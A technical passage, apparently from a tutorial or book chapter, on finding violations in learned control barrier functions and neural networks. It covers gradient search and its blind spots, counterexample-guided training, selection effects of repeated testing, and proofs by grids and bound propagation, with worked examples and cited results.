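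A usable L is hard to find. For a network of ReLU or tanh units, multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer stretches distances gives a valid upper bound on the slope of h, but this bound is usually far above the network's steepest slope. In ten dimensions, an L ten times too large raises the number of samples needed for the guarantee by a factor of ten billion. For the rate margin of a ReLU network, there may be no finite L, because ∇h jumps between linear pieces and the margin can be far below zero on an arbitrarily small piece.

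The harm from a shallow violation depends on what happens just outside the safe set. Let α(h) = γh, and suppose that at every reachable state, some input keeps the rate of change of h at or above −γh − d. Then h + d/γ falls no faster than exponentially, and if h starts at zero or above, h never drops below −d/γ. A designer can tolerate such a violation by ensuring that no unsafe state has h above −d/γ.

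The leaning load shows how this reasoning can fail. Its rate margin is only −0.2 at the boundary x = 1.2, but the motor is too weak to hold the load anywhere beyond x = 1. The violation therefore grows as the load moves out, and no fixed d covers the states it reaches.

### What an exact solver found and gradient search missed

Usually nobody knows how many violations a search has missed. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, could count them for small ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and each pixel could change by at most ε. For each test image, their solver either found a change that made the classifier fail or proved that none existed. They then ran projected gradient descent on the same images.

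Four of their networks share an architecture and training method but differ in the ε at which they were designed to be robust. The solver reached a definite result for every test image on all four networks.

| Permitted change ε | Wrong with no change | Gradient search | Exact solver | Share of failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
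| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column leaves out images that the network gets wrong without any change, since finding those takes no search. Among the remaining vulnerable images, gradient search missed about one in nine at ε = 0.1 and more than two in five at ε = 0.4. The miss rate depends on more than the size of the box, since the search missed at least 28% on a network trained by a different method, also at ε = 0.1.

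Tjeng and colleagues then looked at which images the search had missed. The solver can compute the smallest change that makes the classifier fail on a given image. They grouped the vulnerable images by the size of this change and measured how often a run from one random start succeeded in each group. The success rate was very high when a small change was enough, but it dropped sharply as the smallest failing change approached the limit ε. They attribute this to the basins of attraction, which are smaller when every failing change is nearly as large as the limit allows.

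The failure region shrinks quickly as the smallest failing change approaches the permitted limit. Suppose that the margin falls at the same constant rate in each of ten coordinates, so the failures occupy one corner of the permitted box. They fill 0.25% of the box's volume if the smallest failing change is half the limit, but only about 3 parts in 10 billion if it is nine-tenths of the limit. The margin also falls less far below zero, because less of the permitted change remains after it reaches zero.

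With such a straight slope, a gradient run would still reach the corner from any starting point. The misses must therefore come from the combination of small failure regions and a curved margin that leads runs elsewhere. The comparison by smallest change used only one start per image, so it measures basin size, and a search with many restarts would miss fewer images.

Tjeng and colleagues concluded from the sharp drop that someone could make a network falsely appear robust under gradient search by training it so that its failures lie close to the limit.

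### Failures planted near the limit

A later benchmark, *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), comes close to that recipe. They wanted test cases with known failures that ordinary attacks can't find, to check whether verifiers (programs that try to prove a network correct) ever wrongly report success. They trained 26 small networks on random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers with random labels. In each network they planted ten failures, each made by adding a chosen change to a chosen input. Each change moved every number in the input by at least 98% of the permitted limit, which put the failure next to a random corner of the permitted box. With 25 numbers per input, the box has about 33.5 million corners.

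The training loss had two parts. The first pushed the network to misclassify each planted point, but only until the wrong class led by 0.01, because a larger lead made the failures easier to find. In every round, projected gradient descent also searched for input changes that caused misclassification, using up to 150 restarts of 150 steps. The second part of the loss trained the network to classify the resulting inputs correctly. Fixing the newest failures tended to bring back older ones, so the training also reused the search results from the last 300 rounds.

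Zhou and colleagues then attacked each network with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps and with AutoAttack, and kept only the planted cases in which neither attack found a failure, 206 of the 260. This proves that five million gradient steps around a single input can miss a failure whose location the network's makers know. A thousand restarts without a failure bound p at 0.3%, and the planted failures are well within that bound. The result can't be used to estimate how often a search misses failures in ordinary networks, because the training hid these failures on purpose and the filter discarded those the attacks found.

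The measured positions of these failures fit the depth-over-slope bound. In one network, with a permitted change of 0.5, a planted point was on average 0.00026 away from a correctly classified one, measured by the coordinate that changes most. If the training reached its target lead of 0.01, the score difference changes by that amount over 0.00026, a slope of nearly 40. The failures are both shallow and steep. In a second network, with a permitted change of 0.2, the average distance was 0.00073.

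As intended, the benchmark also exposed errors in three established verifiers, which reported proofs that no failure existed for some inputs where one had been planted. In two of them, the error came from a shared software package that mishandled one type of layer. Cryptographic constructions can hide a network's failures more thoroughly than this kind of training, making them computationally infeasible to find without a secret key.

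No one plants failures in a barrier in practice, but training a barrier with the second half of the loss is standard. This training removes the violations that its search can find and has no effect on the others.

### Flat stretches

The planted failures had slopes around them that led nowhere useful. On a plateau, noise reduces the search to a random walk, but the change is gradual, and one can calculate when it happens. Over T steps, a run on a constant slope g travels a distance ηgT downhill, while the noise spreads it by σ√T in that direction. The slope prevails only after

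T = (σ/(ηg))²

steps. With η = 0.001 and σ about 0.006, as in the earlier example, this takes 40 steps on a slope of 1 and 4,000 steps on a slope of 0.1. A run of 200 steps on the gentler slope is therefore mostly a random walk, even though every gradient it computes is correct.

Even a very long walk is worse than fresh starting points at finding the well. A walk that has just entered a region tends to stay there for a while, so its visits to the well are clustered, and for the same total number of visits, the first comes later on average.

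A known result about training networks describes the same difficulty in a different setting. The parity of a subset of the bits in an n-bit input is +1 if the subset contains an even number of ones and −1 if it contains an odd number. Suppose gradient descent with a squared loss trains a network F to reproduce the parity χ of one unknown subset. In the gradient with respect to the weights, the only term that depends on the subset is −2E[χ∇F], where E is the average over all inputs. Parities of different subsets are uncorrelated, so the squared sizes of this term sum to 4E|∇F|² over all 2^n subsets.

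That total is fixed and shared among 2^n candidates. With 30 bits, there are about a billion candidates, and the informative term is typically about 1/16,000 the size of ∇F. If the noise in each step is much larger than this term, training looks nearly the same whichever subset is correct.

The result is proved only for the search for weights, but the search for states in the one-well example has a similar structure. If the centre b of the well is equally likely to lie anywhere, the gradient at a fixed state x is non-zero only when b lies within 0.1 of x, which has probability p. The gradient at x is zero for every other position of the well.

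### Slopes that lead away from the violation

A margin can also have a clear slope everywhere and still lead most runs away from the failure region. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes one way this happens. A classifier's margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. A search can lower it by reducing the correct class's score or by raising another class's score. When these require moving the input in opposite directions, the search follows whichever term is steeper at the current point. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the input can range from −2 to 2. A search starting at 0 follows the steeper term to 2, where the classifier is still correct, and misses the failure at −2.

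The rate margin of a barrier is also a sum of terms, so the same thing can happen there. Write it as m = R + γh, where R is the fastest rate of change of h that any input can achieve. For a worked case on the interval from −2 to 2, let γ = 1 and h(x) = 2.2 − x, so that every state counts as safe. Let R(x) be 0.5x for x ≥ −1 and 6x + 5.5 below that. Then

- for x above −1, the margin falls to the right with slope −0.5 and ends at 1.2 at x = 2;
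- for x below −1, it falls to the left with slope 5 and reaches −2.3 at x = −2.

Three-quarters of starting points lie to the right of −1, and runs from there end at the harmless edge. Near x = 0, the term R falls towards the violation, but h falls twice as fast in the opposite direction, so the sum falls in that direction too.

A few restarts fix the problem in one dimension but may not in ten. Suppose ten such functions, one per coordinate, are added together and the total is raised by 21, so that it is negative only when all ten coordinates are close to −2. Each coordinate starts on the right side of its ridge with probability 1/4, so a run succeeds with probability (1/4)^10, about one in a million, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes 3.1 million restarts. The probability is this low even though the function has moderate slopes and no plateau or narrow spike.

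The remedy that Ma and colleagues propose also works here. Their search splits each 100-step run into two stages. The first 20 steps follow only one of the two terms, alternating between them at each restart, and the remaining 80 follow the full margin. In the ten-dimensional example, descending the R terms alone moves every coordinate towards −2 from any start. If the first stage is long enough to carry each coordinate past its ridge, every run that begins with R succeeds.

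The tests covered 17 published defences for a classifier of small colour photographs. Plain projected gradient descent was run with 5 restarts of 100 steps each. The table gives the share of images the classifier still gets right under each search, so lower figures mean stronger searches.

| Defence | Plain gradient search | Two-stage search | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.45% |
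| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 39.91% | 34.19% |

Adversarial interpolation looked like the best of the 17 defences under plain gradient search, but it was the third worst under AutoAttack. The plain search overstated its accuracy by at least 36 percentage points, and the true error may be larger because AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on accuracy. For standard adversarial training, the three searches agree to within a percentage point. A search that works well on one network may therefore be badly misleading on another of the same kind.

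The two-stage search also took much larger steps at first and shrank them gradually, so not all of its advantage comes from splitting the margin. A cleaner comparison used the same 20-step attack with different objectives. On four networks with strongly unequal gradients, raising the rival's score alone succeeded more often than lowering the full margin, but it succeeded less often on the network with standard adversarial training.

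Ma and colleagues say that neither random restarts nor momentum easily overcomes the problem. This makes sense if one term dominates almost everywhere in the permitted box. New starting points then have the same misleading slope, and momentum only reinforces the direction in which the gradients already point.

Label smoothing during training is part of the cause, and three of the worst-affected defences use it. It sets the training target for the correct class below 100% and spreads the remainder evenly over the other classes. The other classes' scores then hardly vary with the input, so their gradients shrink. Ma and colleagues used label smoothing to retrain an ordinary network whose accuracy under plain gradient search had been zero. Its accuracy under the plain search rose to 10.86%, but the two-stage search still reduced it to zero. For a network with adversarial training, smoothing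 raised accuracy under the plain search from 45.32% to 51.15%, while accuracy under the two-stage search fell from 44.70% to 44.54%.

A barrier trained towards fixed target values may develop similar weaknesses, although the experiments cover only classifiers. A tester can check for them with little compute by running the search on R alone and on h alone, evaluating the full margin along both paths, and seeing whether either path reaches a lower value than the search on m did.

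### Errors that h does not register

All the violations so far show up as a negative margin somewhere, so a good enough search would find them. But the search can't detect dangerous states that the learned function scores as safe. If such a state has h = 0.8, a program that minimises h moves away from it, however good the optimiser. Harmful text that gets past BarrierSteer is an example, and finding it requires another way to recognise harm.

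The rate margin catches some of these errors, since a doomed state usually leads to one where h falls too fast. This works only if the equations behind the margin are right. For example, a car at distance s from a wall, travelling at speed v, can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/16, so h = s − v²/16 is a correct barrier. Full braking keeps h constant, so the rate margin is α(h), which is never negative in the safe set, and no search over s and v can find a violation.

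On ice, the brakes can slow the car at only 2 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second and 50 metres from the wall, h is still 25, because road grip is not an input to the barrier, but the car now needs 100 metres to stop. The original search missed no failures within its domain, but that domain did not include braking strength. Once the tester adds it as a third variable, the error is easy to find. With a braking limit of 2, the best achievable rate of change of h is −0.75v, so at 20 metres per second the margin on the boundary is −15.

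If nobody can list the missing variables, a tester can compare the barrier with a separate measure of danger. A simulator can compute c(x), the smallest gap between the vehicle and any obstacle during a journey that starts from state x, with negative values for a collision. The search then minimises c(x) over the states with h(x) ≥ 0. Such simulators often provide no derivatives, and each evaluation requires simulating a complete journey, so in practice the tester may be limited to random sampling.

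### A small set in the path of many trajectories

Malik, Tariq and Akhtar (2026), in *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities*, ran both kinds of test on the same learned function, and the second found failures that the first had missed. They wanted to find the starting states from which a vehicle will settle onto a given path without breaking its limits on the way. Their examples are a wheeled vehicle with four state variables, which follows a circle or a sine curve, and a simplified drone with six. They trained a network v and accepted a state if v was below a threshold c. In barrier notation, h = c − v.

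The acceptance rule is sound if every accepted state meets a decrease condition. After 1, 2, 4 or 8 units of time, v must be lower than at the start, and the vehicle must have stayed within its limits. States in a small inner region around the path are exempt because a separate interval calculation covers them. A state that fails the condition is a counterexample. Malik and colleagues searched for counterexamples by random sampling, without gradient steps, and lowered c until the accepted set contained none of those they had found.

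The final test drew a million fresh samples. In seven of twelve training runs, it found a counterexample that forced the threshold down again, even though the best candidates had already been retested on 500,000 samples. For the drone, this happened in all four runs.

As an independent check, Malik and colleagues drew another million states for each of the three cases and simulated the vehicle from every state that at least one of four trained networks accepted. There were 641,790 such states for the circle, 815,296 for the sine curve and 135,702 for the drone. In each case, exactly one of these states led the vehicle out of its limits, and simulations with finer time steps confirmed all three. By their theorem, an accepted set with no counterexamples contains no such state, so the earlier million-sample test had missed counterexamples in all three cases.

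A million samples have a 37% chance of missing a region that fills a millionth of the box. If none of them is a counterexample, counterexamples almost certainly occupy at most 0.0014% of the box, but that does not limit how many starting states are unsafe. Malik and colleagues point out that a function can decrease everywhere outside a set of very small volume while most trajectories diverge.

Their proof also shows why the two quantities can differ. As long as the decrease condition holds, a vehicle that starts at an accepted state keeps reaching accepted states with lower v. If the vehicle eventually leaves its limits, the condition must have failed at some accepted state on the trajectory, and that state is a counterexample. Every unsafe trajectory from an accepted state therefore passes through the set of counterexamples, however small the set is, and many trajectories can pass through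 the same few states.

The ten-dimensional well is an extreme case. If the system follows ẋ = −x, every state moves towards the origin, where we place the well. The well fills 2.5 × 10^−13 of the box, so a search with uniform starts would need twelve trillion restarts. But every point in the box is within 3.2 of the origin, and that distance shrinks by a factor of e in each unit of time. Every trajectory that starts in the box therefore enters the well within 3.5 units of time and reaches the failure region within another 0.7, so simulating any one of them for that long is enough to find the failure.

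It therefore makes sense to start some runs from states along simulated trajectories, which are concentrated where the system spends its time. Each simulation takes many steps but yields many starting points. But these points depend on the controller and disturbances in the simulation. A gust of wind or a deliberate attack can push the system to states that no simulated trajectory visited, so some starts should remain uniform.

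## Training the barrier against the search

A violation shows that the barrier is invalid and identifies a state where the network has to change. Engineers therefore feed the search results back into training, in a loop called counterexample-guided synthesis.

1. Train h on randomly sampled states until the loss is small.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run the search on the current h.
3. Add the violations to a stored set of training states.
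4. Update the weights by gradient steps on a loss that penalises negative margins at the stored states.
5. Go back to line 2, and stop when a search is clean or the time runs out.

Some programs skip line 3 and train only on the newest violations. That saves memory, but older violations can then return, as they did in the benchmark with planted failures.

Write θ for the weights and D for the search domain. The loop tries to solve

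max over θ of min over x in D of m_θ(x).

The search handles the inner minimum, and the weight updates handle the outer maximum. If the true minimum is at least zero, the barrier has no violation of that kind in D. Most papers flip the sign and minimise the worst violation, which makes this a min-max problem.

### The gradient of a worst case

To raise the lowest margin, the program needs its gradient with respect to the weights. For a fixed domain, the envelope theorem allows the program to compute this gradient by finding the worst state x*, holding it constant and differentiating m_θ(x*). The worst state moves when the weights change, but because x* is a minimum, this move has no first-order effect on the margin.

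The rate margin has no fixed domain. It applies where h_θ(x) ≥ 0, and that set changes with the weights. Luo and Ma derive the correction for this case. If x* lies on the boundary, the gradient of the lowest margin is

∇_θ m(x*) − ν∇_θ h(x*), with ν = |∇_x m|/|∇_x h|,

and if x* lies inside the safe set, ν is zero. The extra term reflects a second way to repair a violation, which is to lower h at that state until it no longer counts as safe.

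In the leaning-load example, the correction term reverses the sign of the gradient. Let h(x) = c − x, where c is the only trainable number and starts at 1.2. With α(h) = h, the rate margin is 1 + c − 2x, which is lowest at the boundary x = c, where it equals 1 − c = −0.2. With x held at 1.2, the margin rises by 1 for each unit of c, so an update without the correction would raise c, which enlarges the safe set and makes the worst margin lower. Here ν = 2, so the corrected gradient is 1 − 2 = −1. The corrected update lowers c, and the worst margin reaches zero at c = 1, which is correct because the motor can hold the load only up to x = 1.

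### When the inner search falls short

A search rarely returns x* exactly. The state it returns has a margin at least as high as the true minimum, so the loss understates the worst violation. The gradient at that state may also differ from the gradient at x*, so an update that fixes the violation there can worsen the one at x*.

Liu and colleagues describe this problem and a related one they call deadlock, in which reducing one violation creates another elsewhere. To address both, they move a batch of states at once during the search and update the barrier using a weighted sum over the worst of them. A softmax makes each weight proportional to the exponential of the violation, so violations of 2, 1 and 0 get 67%, 24% and 9% of the weight. (The printed loss sums only the softmax weights, which always add up to 1 and so provide no gradient. A working program has to multiply each weight by its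 violation.) The method needs large batches to perform well. Luo and Ma likewise found that averaging the gradient over several local minima was more efficient and more reliable than using one.

Batches smooth out errors that differ from run to run. They do nothing about a failure region that every run in the batch misses.

### Gradient search inside the loop

Luo and Ma train their barrier during reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a controller by trial and error. The program starts with a controller that is safe but earns almost no reward, and it has no equations of motion. Each round has four stages:

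- collect data on the real system, with the current barrier as a guard;
- refit the models that predict the next state;
- retrain the barrier with the noisy search at a fixed temperature;
- improve the controller, subject to the condition that the barrier still covers it.

The guard samples several exploratory actions and takes one whose predicted next states all remain in the safe set. If it finds none, it uses the action chosen by the controller that the barrier covers. On tasks with two to four state variables, this produced no safety violations during training, while earlier methods needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on a simple pendulum. The real trajectories from training are a useful check independent of the search, although they cover only the states that the system visited. Luo and Ma state that they do not aim for a formal guarantee, since neither the search nor the learned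 models provide one.

Liu and colleagues know the equations of their drone and pendulum, and they search only the boundary of the safe set. Before each update, the program draws new boundary states, moves them along the surface towards larger violations and keeps the worst. The form of the barrier lets the network shrink the permitted set but not enlarge it. Training could otherwise remove violations by making the safe set tiny, so the loss includes a term that pushes states near the boundary further inside.

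In simulation, between 99.02% and 99.62% of runs with the trained barrier stayed safe, depending on the controller it had to correct, compared with 78.68% to 80.28% for the hand-designed barrier. However, by the paper's figures, the hand-designed safe set had about 54 times the volume of the learned one, so part of the improvement probably comes from excluding difficult states. On a smaller cart-pole problem, where the largest possible safe set could be computed, the learned set had 95% of that set's volume.

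Neither method produces a proof. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) use gradient search throughout training and run a verifier afterwards. They train a controller together with a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at a target state, is positive elsewhere and decreases along trajectories. The states with V below a level ρ form the region from which the controller can bring the system to the target, so h = ρ − V serves as the barrier. Within this region, each time step must reduce V by a fixed fraction and keep the system inside a chosen box.

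Each training round runs two gradient searches. The program first searches for the lowest value of V on the faces of the box and sets ρ to a fixed multiple of it. It then searches for violations from random states in the box and adds the endpoints to a growing stored set. The main loss term at a stored state is the smaller of its violation and its value of h, or zero if either is negative. An update can therefore repair a state by making the condition hold there or by changing the region to exclude it.

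In the leaning load with c = 1.2, the state x = 1.15 has a violation of 0.1 and h = 0.05, so this loss lowers h. At x = 1.12, the violation is 0.04 and h = 0.08, so the loss raises the margin instead, which increases c. Which repair the loss makes depends only on the values at that state, and it can be the wrong repair for the barrier as a whole.

Two further terms enlarge the region and keep the weights small. Small weights tend to make the functions less steep, which makes the final proof easier. The program starts with a small box and expands it gradually.

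An earlier formulation required V to fall everywhere in the box, including outside the region. For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, the gradient search then kept finding violations throughout training. Restricting the condition to the region solved this problem. In a harder version, where the quadrotor receives only distance readings, the search soon stopped finding violations during training. The final verification took 33 seconds for a pendulum with two state variables and 8.9 hours for the quadrotor with distance readings, which has eight variables counting the estimation errors.

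Yang and colleagues conclude that violations found with little computation are enough to guide training, although the search may not have found every violation. If the verifier cannot prove the condition at the level ρ used in training, the program lowers ρ until the proof succeeds, then narrows down the highest level that works. A missed violation near the edge of the region therefore shrinks the region but does not make the whole attempt fail.

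### Violations from other sources

A verifier can also supply the violations during training. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025) train a barrier until the loss on all sampled states is zero and then check the entire domain. If the check returns a counterexample, the program adds it to the samples and continues training from the current values. Their condition also requires enough slack at the next state to cover any drop in h that a disturbance can cause.

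The loop took about 8 minutes on a system with two state variables and about 12 on a cart-pole with four. These barriers are quadratic polynomials rather than neural networks, and the first has only six coefficients. Shakhesi and colleagues report that the verification time grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Their check can return a false alarm once its boxes become very small, which wastes some training but never causes it to accept an invalid barrier.

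A third option is to map whole regions of violations. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that samples states at random, labels each by whether it violates a condition, and trains a collection of decision trees on these labels. Each tree divides the domain into boxes, and the program keeps the boxes that the trees consistently classify as violating. It then samples new states from those boxes, checks each one exactly, and trains the certificate on the real violations. After a set number of rounds without finding any, it calls a verifier.

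This was compared with a loop that uses projected gradient descent, and each was tuned separately with the same budget. The networks had two layers of 32 units. The figures are averages over three runs. Coverage is the share of truly safe starting states that the final safe set contains.

| System (state variables) | Verifier calls: gradient / regions | Minutes: gradient / regions | Coverage: gradient / regions |
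|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 1.0 / 1.0 | 4 / 2 | 96.9% / 97.4% |
| Unicycle (3) | 1.3 / 1.0 | 97 / 21 | 94.3% / 94.6% |
| Cart-pole (4) | 4.7 / 2.0 | 139 / 33 | 45.9% / 45.0% |
| Model racing car (4) | none finished / 6.3 | over 150 / 29 | none / 61.6% |
| Robot arm (6) | 9.0 / 7.0 | 133 / 29 | 49.0% / 69.9% |

Mapping regions was faster on every system, but its coverage was slightly lower on the cart-pole. Clement and colleagues attribute the lower coverage to curved failure regions, which axis-aligned boxes fit poorly.

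A separate test on the pendulum measured how many training iterations each method needed to reach a verified barrier. Region mapping took 1,563 ± 111, random sampling 1,934 ± 506 and gradient search 2,014 ± 141. Each method had three runs and the spread was wide, so the gap between region mapping and random sampling could be due to chance. Gradient search did no better than random sampling here, which is unsurprising because gradient steps in the one-well example raise the chance of a hit only fourfold in two dimensions, and every run takes many evaluations. Region mapping was clearly better than random sampling on the six-variable robot arm, where it needed 2,129 ± 81 iterations and random sampling produced no verified barrier in 5,000.

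The trees learn from random samples, so a failure region that no sample hits has no effect on them. The coverage target is a chosen fraction of the violating volume, such as 95%, so a small separate region can lie entirely in the remaining 5%.

### Why the loop may never end

Nothing in the loop ensures that an updated barrier is closer to a valid one than the barrier before it. *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees* (Chen, Molu and Fazlyab, 2024) gives this as the reason training and verification can alternate forever.

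In the leaning load example, suppose that the program stores each violation and raises the margin there to zero, but doesn't correct for the moving boundary. The first search finds x = 1.2, and the update sets c to 1.4 to make the margin 1 + c − 2x zero there. The next search finds x = 1.4, where the margin is −0.4, so the update sets c to 1.8. The following update sets c to 2.6. Each update brings the loss on all stored states to zero but doubles the distance between c and its correct value of 1.

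Chen and colleagues restore a guarantee by changing only the last layer once ordinary training has finished. The earlier layers then compute a fixed list of features φ(x), and the barrier is h(x) = w·φ(x) + b. For a system that moves in discrete steps, with x⁺ as the state after x, they require h(x⁺) ≥ γh(x) for a constant γ ≥ 0. In terms of the last layer, this is

w·(φ(x⁺) − γφ(x)) + (1 − γ)b ≥ 0.

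At any given state, the inequality is linear in w and b, as are the requirements on starting and unsafe states. Each state therefore rules out all values of (w, b) on one side of a hyperplane, so the valid last layers form a convex set.

Each violation now permanently rules out the current last layer and all others on the wrong side of the violation's plane. The program next tries a point near the centre of what remains, so each new violation removes a large part of it. With one adjustable number between 0 and 1 and a valid stretch of length 0.01, trying the midpoint each time succeeds within seven rounds. Trying values close to one end might remove only a sliver per round.

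For M features, one barrier function and a set of valid last layers that contains a ball of radius ε, the number of rounds is at most on the order of (M + 1)²/ε². With 32 features and ε = 0.01, this is about 11 million, so the theorem guarantees that the process ends but not that it ends quickly. If the valid set is empty, the cuts may leave no candidates, which proves that no last layer works with these features. The program then has to retrain the whole network. It shrinks all the old weights and adds some random ones, because networks that continue from their old weights often generalise worse. No guarantee covers this outer loop, and the program limits its number of rounds.

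Chen and colleagues still use gradient search to save time. A violation gives an equally valid cut whichever method finds it, so they try projected gradient descent first and call the verifier only if that finds no violation. Only the verifier can end the loop with a valid barrier. In repeated runs on a system with two state variables and a quadrotor with six, fine-tuning the last layer raised the success rate and reduced the running time.

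The drawback of linearity is that the step condition must hold throughout a fixed workspace, including at states with h < 0. The earlier quadrotor formulation failed because of a similar requirement. Chen and colleagues relax this requirement by training several barrier functions together. Each function's next value must be at least a weighted sum of all the functions' current values, with weights that the program learns from data.

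### A clean search after training

A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence of safety after training, because training tends to repair the failures that are easiest to find. Suppose a barrier has two failure regions, and one run reaches the larger with probability 0.05 and the smaller with probability 0.0005. A search of 100 restarts finds the larger region with probability 1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4% and the smaller with probability 1 − 0.9995^100 = 4.9%. The first round of training will almost certainly repair the larger region and leave the smaller one unrepaired.

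If that repair does not affect the smaller region, the next search has a 95.1% chance of finding no violation, which would stop the loop. Before training, a search of the same size had only a 0.6% chance of finding none. The barrier is invalid in both cases. Training has reduced the hit probability p by 99% but has not changed the remaining violation, which may be the deeper of the two.

Training against the search has a selection effect because it mostly leaves the failures that the search is bad at finding. Even if 100 restarts usually expose a fault in barriers that weren't trained this way, a team can't assume they will do so in one that was.

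The closest direct evidence of how often the search misses violations comes from the verifier calls in the comparison by Clement and colleagues. They describe a gradient-based loop that calls the verifier when the search finds no violation, and the verifier may then find one that the search missed. On the robot arm, this loop made nine verifier calls per run on average, so about eight of every nine ended without a proof. This is a rough measure of missed violations, because the number of calls varied by ±10.4 between runs and some calls may have been inconclusive. On the pendulum, every run needed only one call.

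Repeated searching adds a separate error. Suppose each restart finds a violation with probability p = 0.03 and the updates fail to improve the barrier. A single search of K = 100 restarts then comes back clean with probability 4.8%, in line with the usual 95% bound of 3/K. But the training loop searches after every update and stops at the first clean result, and the chance of at least one clean search in 20 rounds is 62%. The search that ended the training therefore cannot serve as a 95% test.

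To avoid this error, the tester can freeze the network and run a new search with a number of restarts fixed in advance. The result then gives a valid upper bound on p. The new search needs 5,990 restarts, about 60 times as many as each round of training used, to have a 95% chance of finding the smaller region with p = 0.0005.

### Testing with a different search

Restarting the same search more times is an inefficient way to find regions that it rarely reaches. A held-out search, which was not used in training, can find them in fewer restarts if it tends to reach different regions. If each of its runs has a 0.02 probability of reaching the smaller region, 100 restarts will find that region 87% of the time.

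The tester needs to change more than the random seed, because a new seed leaves p the same. The tester can start from states along simulated trajectories, follow the terms of the rate margin one at a time, use a different step rule, or replace gradients with random sampling or region mapping. A sensible change addresses a likely cause of misses. On a barrier with large plateaus, for example, new starting points are more likely to help than a new step rule.

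A longer search of the same kind may add little, since it missed most of the planted failures in the benchmark. In the vehicle study by Malik and colleagues, a different kind of test, simulation from accepted states, exposed failures that random sampling had missed during and after training.

A held-out search is useful only while its results stay out of training. If it finds a violation and the engineer uses that violation to repair the barrier, the selection effect extends to this search too. Its next clean result then gives little evidence about the regions that both searches explore poorly. A team that expects several rounds of repair should therefore keep more than one search in reserve and decide in advance which to use last.

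## What can be established after a search finds nothing

A tester can draw conclusions about the states between those a search has visited only by knowing a limit on how much the margin can change from one state to the next. With such a limit, finitely many evaluations can amount to a proof, and a tighter limit means fewer evaluations are needed.

### Covering the domain with tested points

The covering argument for training samples also works for tests. If every state lies within ρ of a tested one, h is nowhere lower than the lowest tested value minus Lρ, where L is the most that h can change per unit of distance. Points from an ordinary search that finds nothing cover the states poorly, because gradient runs cluster where h is low and random starts leave gaps, so a regular grid is a better basis for this argument.

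In the one-well example, L is 10, the plateau is at 0.5 and the failure region is a ball of radius 0.05. A grid with ρ just under 0.05 is enough to determine whether the well exists. If it does, at least one grid point lies in its failure region. If every grid point returns 0.5, h is above 0.5 − 10 × 0.05 = 0 everywhere.

The grid consists of the centres of the cells formed by dividing each side of the box [−1, 1]^n into k equal parts. The corners of a cell are √n/k from its centre, so k must exceed 20√n to keep that distance below 0.05. In two dimensions the smallest such k is 29, which gives 841 points. In ten dimensions it is 64, which gives 64^10 points, or about 1.2 × 10^18. Testing them all at a million evaluations per second would take about 36,500 years.

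In two dimensions, random sampling needs 1,525 points for a 95% chance, nearly twice as many as the grid needs for certainty. In ten dimensions, the grid needs about 94 times as many points as random sampling, though neither is feasible. In *SEEV*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) call proofs by dense sampling computationally prohibitive.

A uniform grid tests more points than necessary where h is high. A tested value h(x) > 0 rules out violations within a distance h(x)/L of x, so an adaptive program can start with large cells. It tests the centre of each cell and discards the cell if h(centre) − Lρ is positive, where ρ is now the distance from the centre to a corner. Otherwise, it cuts the cell in half.

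The same program can search for the minimum of h instead of any point where h is negative. It then discards a cell only if h(centre) − Lρ exceeds the lowest value found so far. If L is valid, this rule never discards a cell that contains the global minimum, a guarantee that the rules for stopping duplicate restarts lack.

Adaptive cells don't help in the one-well example. Each point on the plateau has value 0.5 and clears a radius of only 0.05, because L must be large enough for the steep sides of a well that might be anywhere. If the tester knew that the slope in some part of the box was at most 0.5, one point there would clear a radius of 1. A practical proof therefore needs a separate slope limit for each part of the domain.

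### Bounding a network on a box

Bound propagation derives such limits from the weights. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the verifier α,β-CROWN does this. Given a box of states, it replaces each nonlinear unit with two straight lines, one below the unit's output and one above. For a ReLU unit whose input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the lines are

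sz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where s can be any number from 0 to 1. If z cannot change sign on the box, the unit is already linear there and the replacement is exact.

The program works backward from the output to the state, layer by layer. It uses the lower line for a unit whose output has a positive weight and the upper line for one whose output has a negative weight. This gives a linear function a·x + c that lies below the margin throughout the box. Its minimum over the box is at a corner that can be read directly from the signs of a. According to Li and colleagues, one such pass takes about as long as an ordinary backward pass for a gradient.

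A network with two units shows the steps. On the interval from −1 to 1, let

m(x) = 0.7 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 0.5).

The true minimum is 0.2, for every x from 0.5 upwards. The first unit has a negative weight, so the program uses its upper line, (x + 1)/2. For the second it uses the lower line, s(x − 0.5). Together they give

m(x) ≥ 0.2 − 0.5x + s(x − 0.5).

With s = 0, the lowest value of the right-hand side is −0.3. With s = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound is −0.05, which is the best for any s. Because this bound is still negative, the result is inconclusive, even though the margin itself is not negative.

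We can now split the interval at zero. On the left half, both units output zero, and m is exactly 0.7. On the right half, the first unit outputs x, and s = 1 gives m(x) ≥ 0.7 − x + x − 0.5 = 0.2. Both bounds are positive, which proves that m is positive on the whole interval.

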